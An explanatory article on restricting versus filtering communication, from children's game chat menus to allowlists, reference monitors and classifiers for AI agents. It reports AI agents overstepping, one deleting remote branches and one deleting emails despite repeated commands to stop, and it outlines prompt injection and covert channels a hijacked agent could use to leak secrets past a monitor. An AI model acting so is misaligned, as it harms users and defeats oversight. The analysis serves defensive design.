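# Restricting what users can say or AI agents can do: safety guarantees, costs and workarounds

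## What is the difference between restricting messages or actions and checking them?

Software that carries messages between people, or carries out actions for them, can limit harm by checking or by restricting. A system that checks lets users write or do what they like, but examines each message or action as it comes and stops those that look harmful. Under restriction, users can choose only from what the designers decided beforehand was acceptable. Some children's online games restricted chat this way, letting a child pick a ready-made sentence or type only words from an approved dictionary. Builders of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, have since adopted restriction for much the same reason, which is that they doubt any checker will catch everything.

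### Filters and allowlists

A filter has to sort messages that nobody has seen before. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which refuses whatever is on the list and permits everything else. Engadget's *MMO Family* (2012), a column on online games for families, pointed out that a word can be innocent in one sentence and abusive in another. Designers knew this well before then. In Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007), the game designer Randy Farmer recalled advising Disney in 1996 on a virtual world for children. His team already thought text filters were no good for stopping children from upsetting one another, and enough human moderators would have cost far too much, so they told Disney to leave chat out.

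An allowlist (called a "whitelist" in older sources) specifies what the software permits, and the software refuses everything else by default. This is also a check in a loose sense, because the software still has to look at each message. But it only has to determine whether the message is on the list, which a few lines of code can do the same way every time. A filter has to determine whether the message is harmful, which requires judgement about meaning and context. With an allowlist, people make that judgement earlier, when they write the list, and have more time to think.

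Two principles of computer security favour this arrangement. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set them out in 1975, among eight design principles for protecting computer systems. One of the two, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser in 1965, means that a system starts from no access and its designers must justify each permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designers of any large system will give some items too little thought. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions lets something through, and in ordinary use people may never notice.

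"Least privilege" means that every program and every user should have only the powers their job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. A system can permit by exception and still violate least privilege. For example, a menu that offers "delete everything" beside "read my mail" permits by exception, but it gives a mail reader far more power than it needs.

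Working products often combine a list with a filter. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic decisions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed allowlist that lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them afterwards. Everything else, including web requests and commands to the operating system, goes to a classifier, a separate language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the user authorised the latest action. This classifier is a filter that handles context far better than a list of rude words does, but it still judges each action afresh.

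### From loose restrictions to tight ones

Chat restrictions range from a blocklist, the loosest, to no chat at all. The next step up from a blocklist is dictionary chat, in which users write their own messages, but only with words on an allowlist. Toontown Rewritten, a fan-made revival of a Disney game, has a system of this kind that replaces any word outside its dictionary with an animal noise, according to Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus*. The game also keeps a blocklist, which is useful because permitted words can combine into phrases that the designers would never permit.

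A stricter option is a sentence builder, in which users assemble messages from drop-down lists of words or short phrases, within a grammar that the designers fixed. In menu chat, such as the original SpeedChat in Disney's Toontown, users pick complete, pre-written messages and cannot type. Some sites remove chat altogether. ModSquad, a company that moderates online communities, thought this was a poor choice for anyone who wants players to have fun. Its guide for moderators, *Learning the "Dictionary Dance"*, covers most of these options.

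In dictionary chat and sentence builders, designers approve the parts of a message and hope the combinations are harmless. A dictionary of 1,000 words allows 1,000⁵ possible five-word messages, or a million billion. Most are nonsense, but nobody can read through the rest to find the vile ones. Menu chat lets designers approve whole sentences, and one person can read a menu of 100 in a morning. This checks only the wording, so users can still agree to give an approved sentence another meaning.

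An AI agent works in a loop. A program around the language model, called the harness, gives the model the user's request and the results so far, and the model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run one function with stated arguments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. One tool call reads today's calendar. Another sends an email, with the boss's address and the message text as arguments.

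The loosest arrangement is an open shell, in which the agent may issue any command the operating system accepts. A tool allowlist confines it to certain functions, such as reading the calendar and sending email. Designers can also limit the arguments, so that email goes only to addresses within the company, or fix the sequence of actions. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call "plan-then-execute", the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside content, and nothing it reads later can add to the list. Their tightest design, the "action selector", is close to menu chat. For example, a customer-service bot picks from a few prepared actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order, and never sees what the action returns.

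These restrictions cannot be strictly ranked by how much they limit an agent. A fixed sequence of tool calls can still leave the arguments unrestricted, and a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them can do almost anything. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on controlling agents, contrasts a function that sends a stated amount of money to a stated recipient with one that runs any Python program. The payment's effect is clear from its arguments, but including the Python function on the list is equivalent to giving the agent an open shell. For this reason, Anthropic's auto mode sets aside users' standing permissions for all Python commands, which would let almost any action bypass the classifier.

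A policy is the rule that decides which messages or tool calls to allow. A fixed policy works poorly for a general-purpose agent. Sending money is right when the user has asked the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. Even a policy for the refund alone is hard to write in advance, because nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has looked at the account. A tool allowlist for the task would have to permit payments of any size to anyone. Tiffany and colleagues therefore favour a stateful policy, which decides based on what the agent has already done and read. It can require the agent to list the past week's transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount in that list.

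Software outside the model has to enforce the policy, because the model might ignore it. This software, called a reference monitor, checks every action against the policy before it runs. If the agent in the refund example proposes a payment to an account that is not among last week's senders, the monitor blocks it. The idea goes back to US Air Force security planning in the early 1970s. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in a US government catalogue of security controls, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model acting as a classifier can check every action, but people can hardly analyse it completely.

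### Four threats

How well a restriction works depends on whom or what it has to stop. A menu of friendly sentences works best against a stranger who addresses an unwilling listener. Disney had this case in mind in 1996, when, according to Habitat Chronicles, it wanted no child to suffer harassment "even if they don't know they are being harassed". The stranger has to convey an insult without the listener's help, and the menu offers very little to build one from.

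Two users who cooperate are much harder to stop. They can agree on a code and then pass information through any choice that one makes and the other can see. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. ModSquad gave the example of a child who answers a question about age by typing a row of dots for the other user to count, so that only punctuation passes through the filter. ModSquad advised moderators that no method is foolproof, including menus.

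In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, to make it act against its user. The attacker may never contact the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. One file might contain instructions to read other files and send them to the attacker. To be safe, designers often assume that the agent has been hijacked and will propose whatever tool calls the attacker wants. Tiffany and colleagues make this assumption and extend it to an attacker who has altered the model itself.

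A hijacked agent and its attacker are in effect two cooperating users. The agent can encode information in any permitted action the attacker can observe. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their own system could leak secrets this way, through the timing or order of permitted calls.

The remaining threat is that an agent may err without any attacker, through misplaced initiative or a misunderstanding. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of such errors, a user asked for a clean-up of "old branches" (superseded lines of work in a code repository). The agent began deleting branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) concerns Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who had connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and instructed it to seek approval. Yue reported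 that the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its conversation history to save space. It then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to shut it down on the computer that hosted it.

Yue's instruction was text in the model's working memory, and such text can be lost. If the harness had offered no delete function, the model could not have deleted the emails, whatever it forgot. A list of allowed tools helps less when the agent misuses a tool that the task requires. For example, an agent asked to delete branches needs a tool that can also delete the wrong ones.

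### Guarantees and measured rates

A guarantee here means that, under stated assumptions, a system cannot produce a particular outcome. If the assistant that sends John Doe the day's schedule has committed itself to reading the calendar and then sending one email to his address, an attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry cannot make it write to anyone else or call any other tool. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. The guarantee covers only which tools are called and who receives the email, so the planted text could still alter the body of the email in any way the attacker likes, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

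Tiffany and colleagues assume, among other things, that the request really comes from the user, that the tools behave as their documentation describes, and that no tool call can bypass the monitor. If any of these assumptions is false, the guarantee does not hold at all.

A filter usually comes with a measured rate instead. For agents, the common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of zero for three Claude models running in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. They were not independent, because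 each scenario was repeated ten times, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the testers optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would optimise them against the current one. Second, even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models and we can learn little about the classifier from the test. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

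The classifier performs well but makes mistakes. In a separate Anthropic experiment, it blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, though 52 is a small sample. Anthropic says that auto mode relies on classification and does not eliminate risk.

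A guarantee is not always better than a filter. A system that refuses every request has a perfect safety guarantee but zero utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks a system completes. A filter can also catch harms that nobody knows how to list, such as a deletion that goes slightly beyond what the user meant.

Some systems rely on both kinds of evidence. In Sapien, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without seeing any outside content that might carry an injection, and a monitor then enforces it. On the assumptions above, the monitor guarantees that no call outside the policy will run. But the model can make mistakes when writing the policy, so researchers can only measure how often it matches what the user wanted. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions. If an injected instruction leads the agent to give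 up on the task, Sapien does not intervene, because the agent has made no forbidden call.

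## How did children's games build chat from approved words and sentences?

### Disney's standard

In 1996, Disney consulted Randy Farmer about HercWorld, a virtual world it was planning to go with its forthcoming film *Hercules*. Farmer and two partners ran Electric Communities and had already built two online worlds, Habitat and WorldsAway. According to Habitat Chronicles, Disney wanted no swearing, no sex, no innuendo and nothing that would let one child, or an adult posing as a child, upset another. Farmer asked how to decide whether a message broke this rule, and Disney replied that no child would be harassed, even unknowingly.

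The last two words make the standard very hard to meet. Most online services investigate only after a complaint, but a child who does not recognise an insult will not complain. Someone else has to catch it, and with open chat that means either reading everything or relying on a filter that never misses. Farmer's team had ruled out both. One of Disney's people suggested letting children build sentences from a small stock of safe words, but the project's own manager had seen a 14-year-old defeat a system like that within minutes, so the only option left was to have no chat at all.

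Farmer felt they had gutted the project. Without chat, children could not easily coordinate, so they would see one another playing without really being able to play together. Disney never built HercWorld.

The idea that eventually worked came from Brian Bowman, who had worked with Farmer's company on a children's world for Cartoon Network and later ran the online side of Zoog Disney, a block of television for pre-teens. Bowman proposed letting children choose from dozens of complete sentences, written in advance to suit the activities in a small two-dimensional world. The project's manager at Electric Communities called it "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubted that it was ever very popular. But the trial was short and Disney was nervous, so its run is poor evidence about whether children disliked the menus.

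### SpeedChat

Disney tried menu chat again in 2002 with SpeedChat, made for Toontown, an online game where players are cartoon animals who fight robots called Cogs. Three of the people behind it, Shochet, Ranalli and Schell (2011), described two dangers of ordinary chat in *Multi-User Interactive Communication Network Environment*, a patent application that continues one filed in 2003. A stranger could draw out a child's address, phone number or school with a series of questions, and any user could start talking to any other without permission.

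A player who clicks the SpeedChat icon sees a first menu with entries such as "Hello", "Happy", "Battle" and "Toontasks". Some entries are complete messages, and others open a further menu. "Battle", for instance, leads to "Nice shot", "Missed me", "Run" and "We are in trouble". This keeps each menu short even if there are many messages. The application's first menu has seven entries. If every menu had seven, three levels could hold 343 messages, each within three clicks.

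Some of the sentences depend on what the player is doing. "Toontasks" leads to "My tasks", which lists sentences about the player's current assignments, such as "I need to recover a blackboard from the Cogs in Toontown Central". The game fills in the object and the place from its record of the player's tasks. The designers can therefore approve a pattern instead of every sentence, because the only words that can go into it are names they made up. The menu can also change when the player meets a different character or when night falls in the game, and in December it can offer "happy holidays". Choosing "Wave" makes the player's character wave.

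When a player picks a sentence, their computer sends the game's server an identifier, such as "message 1", instead of the text. The server forwards the identifier to the players who should receive it, normally everyone whose character is nearby. Each recipient's computer looks up the identifier in its own stored list of phrases and displays the matching one. Shochet and colleagues pointed out that a German child could talk to a Japanese child this way, because their computers would hold the same messages in different languages.

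This design also makes tampering much less useful. A player who alters their copy of the game can send any identifier, but the other child's computer can display only entries from its own approved list. If the sender's computer checked messages and sent them as text, that player could switch off the check and write anything.

Shochet and colleagues gave several reasons for menus that are unrelated to strangers. Typing is slow for young children, some disabled players and anyone on a console without a keyboard. Players who type freely to a computer-controlled character also tend to type nonsense, which a menu prevents. The inventors also argued that SpeedChat complied with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a US law, because players could send only predetermined words and phrases. This was the inventors' own reading of the law, and it applies only to what players send through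 the menu.

Players could send a menu message privately by choosing a name from their friends list and then "Whisper". This opened the same SpeedChat menu, so whispering gave them no additional phrases.

### Secret codes

Children who knew each other from school would want to say more than the approved phrases allowed, so Toontown let them unlock typing with one friend at a time. A player clicks "Get a Secret" and the server produces a random string of symbols. The player gives it to a friend outside the game, and the friend types it into a box in Toontown. The server checks the string and lets the two type to each other.

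In the application's example, an unused code expires after two days, and a player who asks again gets a new one. A friendship that began with a valid code can last until either player ends it. Other players nearby see "meow, meow" or "bark, bark" instead of the typed messages, depending on the character's species. The inventors also allowed for a filter to delete bad language, phone numbers and addresses from the typed chat, and for a lock that parents could use to keep a child on the menus.

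According to Farmer, Disney meant children to print their codes, with a parent's permission, and hand them over in the playground, so that they would not be chatting with strangers. Habitat Chronicles calls this a way for Disney to get round its own standard, which seems right, because the menu of sentences no longer protected two players from each other once they had exchanged a code.

But a code shows only that two players have some means of contact outside the game. The patent application lists email, fax and post alongside handwritten notes and meeting face to face. An adult who was already emailing a child could get a code as easily as a classmate. Some players posted their codes on message boards, and Farmer supposed, without much conviction, that these players were adults or people who already knew each other. The two-day expiry would have helped a little with codes posted this way.

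The codes also relied on SpeedChat's menus, which had no sentence for spelling out a random string such as a code. A stranger who met a child only inside Toontown should therefore have been unable to pass one on, but players soon found a way to do so using the furniture in their characters' houses.

### Typing from a dictionary

Toontown later added SpeedChat Plus, a typed chat limited to an approved dictionary, which its fan-made revival, Toontown Rewritten, still runs. In the revival, it is off by default for new accounts until the account holder turns it on through the game's website. Players who leave it off cannot type or communicate with players who use it. According to the Toontown Rewritten Wiki, if a player types something outside the dictionary, a single animal noise replaces the whole message, including any permitted words. Optional predictive text helps players avoid this by suggesting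 the closest permitted word as they type.

The choice of words in the dictionary matters as much as the mechanism. Disney's original version banned all numbers, whether written as digits or words. This kept players from sharing phone numbers, house numbers and ages, but it also kept them from saying how many of something they needed. Toontown Rewritten allows most numbers from 1 to 137, some larger ones that come up in the game, and many harmless words that Disney had left out, including slang and some brand names. Its players can discuss the game more precisely, but they can also tell strangers their age.

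The revival accepts only the basic character set used for English, so its dictionary can't include most of the world's languages, and an Arabic word turns into question marks. Because SpeedChat uses identifiers, the designers could have added Arabic by translating the menu once. To add it to dictionary chat, they would have to choose a new set of safe words and reconsider what those words mean in combination.

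Club Penguin, another online world for children, offered a choice between menu chat, called Ultimate Safe Chat, and Standard Safe Chat, in which players typed their own messages. A filter screened the typed messages, and human moderators provided a further check.

Lance Priebe, who created Club Penguin, had started with open chat. According to RocketSnail's *Penguin Chat*, his own history of the game, visitors to his chat world Experimental Penguins in 2000 typed a name and started talking, with no account or password. It drew more than 25,000 visitors a month. In late 2004 Priebe wrote a four-page plan for a safe virtual world for children and listed three problems to solve first: the server could hold only about 100 people at once, there was no income, and chat had to be safe for children. He tried out solutions on the players of an interim game, Penguin Chat 3, where moderators walked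 around as snails among the penguins. Club Penguin opened in October 2005.

Disney, which bought Club Penguin in 2007, kept looking for a middle ground between choosing messages from a menu and typing freely. In 2011 it applied for a patent on a chat system that offers phrases as the user composes a message. Lane Merrifield, another of Club Penguin's founders, was one of the inventors. Markman, O'Dell and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamically generated phrase-based assisted input*, called the system "safe" because it greatly restricted users' ability to compose inappropriate messages, and "effective" because it left them a broad range of expression. Greatly restricting inappropriate messages was a more modest aim than the one Disney set in 1996.

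### Roblox separates players by age

Roblox, a platform where independent developers publish games and users range from five-year-olds to adults, also once had dictionary chat. According to Safer Schools Together's guide *Raising Digitally Responsible Youth*, users aged 13 and under could type only words the company had approved, while older users had open chat with a blocklist. Younger users could get open chat by entering an earlier date of birth.

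Roblox has since moved to restricting who may talk to whom. In 1996, Disney was mainly concerned about children upsetting each other, whereas Roblox is under pressure over adults who befriend children to exploit them. Limiting chat to approved words does little to stop these adults, because they may never write a rude word.

Roblox began requiring an age check for chat in December 2025 in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, and in January 2026 elsewhere. Usually, software estimates the user's age from a video of their face. Users can then chat only with their own age group and those close to it. Those aged 9 to 12, for example, can talk to people up to 15, and those aged 13 to 15 can talk to people from 9 to 17. An exception for "trusted friends", people the user knows, does a similar job to Toontown's secret codes.

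Roblox keeps chat off for children under 9 unless a parent turns it on. It introduced this rule with its age checks and kept it when it launched separate accounts for younger users in June 2026 (Roblox, 2026). Users who have not passed an age check cannot chat at all, whatever age they say they are.

The age groups depend on age estimates, which can be wrong. In a letter to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Roblox gave the average error for users under 18 as 1.4 years. Since the groups are only two to four years wide, many children near a boundary will be put in the wrong one. The company also acknowledged that people can borrow an account or share a device with a sibling, and it watches for users whose behaviour does not match their recorded age. In August 2026 Australia's regulator found that adults could still contact children on the platform (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes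 after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses*).

Splitting chat by age recreated the HercWorld problem. A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old can be on the same football team in a Roblox game with no way to say "pass" to each other. At first Roblox showed a padlock wherever someone outside the reader's age group had spoken, much as Toontown had shown a "meow". In May 2026 it introduced chat summaries meant to help players in other age groups follow the conversation, though the summaries don't let them reply.

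### Twelve messages, and no "hello"

Roblox lets players of all ages use menu chat without an age check. Developers had already begun to build menus of these messages, which Roblox calls "presets", for their own games when *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) gave them until April 26 to meet a set of rules. A game may offer at most 12 presets, and a player may send one every 10 seconds. The 12 cover the whole game, so a developer cannot give goalkeepers a different set from strikers. Each message must be labelled as a preset, look different from typed chat and end without a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

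Roblox's *Preset system guidelines* allow only preset messages about play. "Pass the ball", "Reloading" and "Enemy nearby" are acceptable, but "Where are you from?", "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey" are not. Players may also be given "Thanks", "Nice shot" and "Well played", but not compliments unconnected with the game or slang that could acquire a hidden meaning. Menus of letters or numbers are banned because players could spell with them. Each preset should make sense by itself, although Roblox accepts "OK" as a reply to "Help".

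No developer can fully meet the guideline that presets "must not gain meaning when combined, repeated, or sequenced", because two players can agree that "Reloading" followed by "Ready" means anything they like. A reviewer can reject a menu that someone obviously designed as an alphabet, but cannot tell from the menu what codes its users will invent. Roblox said it set the limit of 12 to prevent misuse, and the 10-second pause slows down any code.

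Disney wrote every line of SpeedChat itself, but on Roblox outside developers write the menus, so Roblox has to set rules for what they may write and check that they follow them. It requires developers to run even their fixed messages through its text filter.

Roblox also planned to take over some of this work. In March 2026 it promised its own preset service for June, with a list of standard messages and the option for developers to add some specific to their game. It said every developer would then have to switch to this service. Roblox's spring plan, *Creator Roadmap 2026* (2026), listed customisable presets for mid-2026.

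It is unclear whether that service launched. At the end of July the guidelines still described only menus that developers build themselves. In September Roblox said on its safety page that users aged 9 to 15 "will also have access" to Quick Words, preset words approved by its safety team. These may be the promised service under another name, but the wording doesn't make clear whether anyone could use them yet. Roblox gave "win" and "go!" as examples, although its rules forbid developers to use exclamation marks.

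### The filter as an alternative

Roblox instead filters the messages of users who are allowed to type, and it has published more about how well its filter performs than Disney ever did about SpeedChat's. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. Roblox (2025) gives the same figure for a model that reads several lines of conversation and decides whether someone is asking for or giving personal details. The company measured this on its own test set of real chats labelled by safety experts, with the model set to wrongly flag 1% of innocent conversations.

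Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion messages a day. If 1% of those set off a false alarm, the filter would wrongly block about 61 million a day. This is only a rough estimate, because the model judges stretches of conversation rather than single messages, and the live settings may differ from those in the test.

The 2% of attempts that get through matter most when someone keeps trying. Roblox has seen users try one wording after another until they find a loophole, and it uses the messages that follow a block to train the model. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, a user would have better than even odds of succeeding within 35 tries. Real attempts are not independent. A user who learns from each failure would need fewer tries, and penalties for repeated violations might stop a user before the 35th.

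The company improved the filter in March 2026. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), small, fast models now pass cases they can't classify confidently to much larger ones, which cut the amount of personal information that got past the filter to one-twentieth of its previous level. This reduction can't be applied to the earlier 2% figure because the two come from different measurements.

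SpeedChat guaranteed that a child would never see a sentence from outside its list, and no filter of this kind does that. That guarantee held only for players who had not unlocked typing, though, and they could say very little, while Roblox's filter lets millions of players say nearly everything they want.

Language makes a larger difference, because a menu only needs to be translated, while developers have to adapt a filter to the ways people evade it in each language. Al Shouk's article reports that Roblox still lacks effective tools for Arabic. The company has turned chat off entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

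Filters also disrupt play. Roblox used to replace a whole message with a row of hash signs if it contained swearing. It gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster. The friend sees only hashes and misses the warning. Since March 2026, software has rewritten messages that contain swearing, so "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!". This reverses the order of menu chat, because the company changes the wording after the player has written the message.

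### What players lose

Farmer worried in 1996 about players losing the ability to coordinate, but menus restore much of it. Shochet and colleagues described two players who use a menu to divide up a job. One says they are going to get a titanium sword, and the other says they are on the way to fight a villain without one. The menu can offer these messages because the designers knew about the sword. Players get stuck when they want to say something nobody foresaw, and this happens sooner with a shorter menu.

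Developers made this complaint when Roblox announced its limit of 12. One pointed out that the four points of the compass would use up a third of it. Another, who worked on a cooperative game, reported that players had been begging for more presets, and expected to have to cut the game's messages or accept chaos in every match. A third asked how players in a trading game could manage with "I'm selling stuff" if the message could not name the item. SpeedChat had handled a similar problem by letting the game fill in the noun. Someone else suggested that traders instead use a separate screen to list what they have and want.

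Several wanted a plain "yes" and "no" so that a team could agree on a plan. Roblox's guidelines permit "confirmations" and accept "OK", but they ban questions and question-and-answer exchanges. They do not make clear whether a player may say no.

The ban on greetings annoyed people most. A post that called it silly and unsporting drew 216 likes, and another developer asked how a preset "Hello" could lead a child into conversation with an adult somewhere else. "Hello" was on SpeedChat's first menu, and it was harmless by Disney's standard because nobody feels harassed by it. Roblox, however, wants to stop people of different ages from getting to know each other, which usually starts with a greeting. Even so, the developers have the stronger argument. As one of them noted, their players can already make their characters wave at each other, so the ban takes away a polite phrase but doesn't stop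 players from greeting each other.

These replies come from people who chose to post on a forum, many of them angry about age checks in general, and they show only what developers expected to lose. Finding out what children lost once the rules applied would require comparing how often teams succeed, or how long children keep playing, under different menus. Roblox planned to tell developers how many of their players send messages and how many messages they send, but not until late 2026.

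## How did players say what the menus left out?

Restricted chat protects people only if four assumptions hold: harmless words make harmless sentences, players can send messages only through the chat, approved phrases keep their intended meaning, and players don't talk somewhere else. Players violated all four, and how much this mattered depended largely on whether the recipient wanted the message.

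Most of the evidence is anecdotal. It comes from a designer's memories, a guide for moderators, journalists who spent a few weeks in a game, and players complaining on forums. There are also a few studies of small groups of children. These sources are good evidence of what players could do, but they don't show what share of players used a workaround or how often one led to harm.

### Harmless words, harmful sentences

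The manager who talked Disney out of a sentence builder in 1996 had seen one fail at KA-Worlds, an online project meant to link sick children in hospitals. According to Habitat Chronicles, the KA-Worlds team spent several weeks building drop-down lists of safe nouns, such as cars and animals, and the grammar to join them. They thought it was perfect until they sat a 14-year-old boy in front of it. Within minutes he had written "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny", and KA-Worlds gave up on the idea. (Engadget later set this scene at HercWorld, but Farmer, who was in the meeting, heard it told about KA-Worlds.)

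The boy's sentence contained no rude word that the team could take off the list. If they had removed "stick", he could have used "put", and removing the animals from a children's game would have left players with much less to talk about. The boy also didn't need the listener's cooperation, because anyone old enough to get the joke would get it without an explanation. The sentence builder therefore failed to protect unwilling listeners, the people it was for. A younger child might see only a strange remark about a giraffe, but Disney's standard covered that child too.

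Menu chat avoids this problem within a single message. In dictionary chat, players can also spread a message over several lines. Collier (2008), in *Top 8 workarounds of kid virtual-world users*, reported that children in Club Penguin put consecutive words in separate speech bubbles. Software that checks one bubble at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. Roblox's model for catching personal information handles this better because it reads several lines together.

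Players can also hide a message inside permitted words. ModSquad described children who told a friend to read only the capitals, so that "Hello Is So" became "His". It advised sites to allow capitals only at the start of a word, which stops players from marking letters in the middle but would still allow "Hello Is So". Because the reader has to decode the message, this trick is more useful to friends swapping details that the designers wanted to keep out than to someone insulting a stranger.

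### Furniture, jumps and pies

After chat was cut from HercWorld, one of the designers mentioned that children would be able to push Roman columns and blocks around to solve puzzles and make buildings. Farmer pointed out that they would arrange the stones to spell "Hi!", an obscenity, or their phone number. He called this "Block-Chat" and summed it up as "If you can put down objects, you've got chat." He had learned this from his own worlds, Habitat and WorldsAway, where players had arranged 100 spare heads with Afro hairstyles into a waterbed.

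Any passer-by can read a word spelled in blocks, so it can upset someone who never agreed to look at it. Engadget's columnist thought designers worried too much about this. By 2012 there were dozens of children's games with movable objects, and a visitor to another player's house was much more likely to find an impressive design than an offensive word. This is one player's impression, but it is plausible, since a rude word in the living room is easy to report and to trace to its author. It is weak evidence about players who use objects to pass a private message and then tidy up.

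Toontown's players used furniture to pass on the secret codes that unlocked typed chat. Soon after the game opened, Disney gave each player a house, where they could invite other players. The house came with a bed, a gumball machine, a chair and an armoire, and Disney later sold more furniture through catalogues.

In the method Farmer described, one player uses the menu to ask another to be friends and come over. The host arranges the furniture, or the picture frames on the wall, into the shape of the first character of the code and says "Okay". The guest writes the character on paper and says "Okay" back. They repeat this for each character, and the guest then types the whole code into the game. Farmer heard about this second-hand, from someone known as the Robin Hood of Neopets.

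There is better evidence for a method that needed no furniture. Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)* quotes instructions from a wiki about Disney's online worlds. To send a number, a player made their character jump that many times. To send a letter, they picked a menu phrase that began with it, such as "Hello!" for H or "Run!" for R. After each letter or number, the sender said "OK" and waited for the other player to say it too, so that they would not lose their place. Disney had approved "Run!" as a harmless phrase to shout in a battle, but had not approved its use as the letter R.

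A child who did not want to be a stranger's friend was still safe, because the code did nothing until the child typed it in. A child who had never heard of the trick would have seen only a cartoon animal hopping about and saying hello. But two players who both wanted to talk could bypass the menu completely. They might be classmates, but they might equally be a child and an adult who had been friendly for ten minutes, and Disney had to worry about children who were willing to talk to such adults. In Farmer's illustration, the new friend's first typed message gives an age, a sex and a state, and asks for the same in return.

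To prevent this workaround, Disney would have had to stop players from doing anything that another player could count or read, which would have removed most of what makes a shared world worth visiting. Farmer concluded that customers will always find a way to connect.

Players also used objects to express feelings. In Whyville, a virtual world for 8- to 16-year-olds with filtered typed chat, a shop sold more than 45 kinds of things to throw at other players. Fields and Kafai (2010), in *Knowing and Throwing Mudballs, Hearts, Pies, and Flowers*, followed about 20 children aged 9 to 12 who played at an after-school club, using field notes, interviews, video of the room and the game's logs. The children threw mudballs and pies in battles, frisbees to play catch, and hearts and kisses to flirt. Twelve of them threw a heart or a kiss at least once. From watching the room, the researchers had thought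 that the girls did not flirt at all, but the logs showed that some of them did.

These examples show how much players can communicate without going through the chat filter. They weren't strictly workarounds, because Whyville sold the hearts and knew what they were for. A thrown pie also reaches the other player whether they want it or not.

In Club Penguin, players invented party games using what the game provided. In "Spin the Fish", a player typed "spin" instead of spinning a fish, announced that it had landed on the penguin they liked best, and went over to say "mwah". A mother of four described on NetFamilyNews how she played a similar game with a lava lamp in another penguin's igloo, after the two had swapped at least a dozen heart symbols. The other penguin then asked her to go steady. She praised Club Penguin's defences against predators, but the other player, quite possibly a child,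 had no way of knowing that she was a married adult.

### New meanings for old words

Petpet Park, a children's game that has since closed, limited chat to words in a dictionary and had live monitors. The dictionary left out numbers and many place names so that children could not say how old they were or where they lived. One player got "Trinidad" through as "train i dad". In the same conversation, "cowboys" stood for the United States and "place with that arch" for St. Louis. A monitor removed the player almost at once, but anyone nearby could already have read the conversation.

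"Train i dad" sounds like "Trinidad", and a patient moderator could add it to a blocklist. "Place with that arch" is harder to stop because it uses words in their ordinary meanings and the reader only has to know something about St. Louis. Even if designers leave a city's name out of the dictionary, players can still identify the city by describing it. The restriction was meant to protect children from revealing too much about themselves, but it did little for a child who was determined to do so.

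In *Penguin Talk*, Tudini (2024) analysed real conversations from Club Penguin and came to a similar view. Children used the restricted language creatively and effectively, especially in small groups, and may have benefited from some of their negotiations, such as those over whether to include another child. But Tudini found that safety "can be elusive" when players use words with more than one meaning.

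Many players had innocent reasons for getting around the restrictions. Free Realms, another children's game, did not let players type numbers, but Engadget found them holding auctions all day by spelling the prices creatively. A restriction that gets in the way of ordinary play gives every player a reason to learn how to evade it.

### Polite insults

The tricks with codes and clues don't work for annoying a stranger, because the stranger has to cooperate. Players of games for a general audience found they could annoy strangers with polite stock phrases instead.

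Hearthstone, a card game from Blizzard Entertainment, matches strangers one-on-one and doesn't let them type messages to each other during the match. Blizzard wanted everyone to play free from harassment, according to PCGamesN's *Why Hearthstone should never ever get text chat*. At launch, players had six phrases, called emotes: "Thanks", "Well Played", "Greetings", "Sorry", "Oops" and a threat, which each character voiced in its own way.

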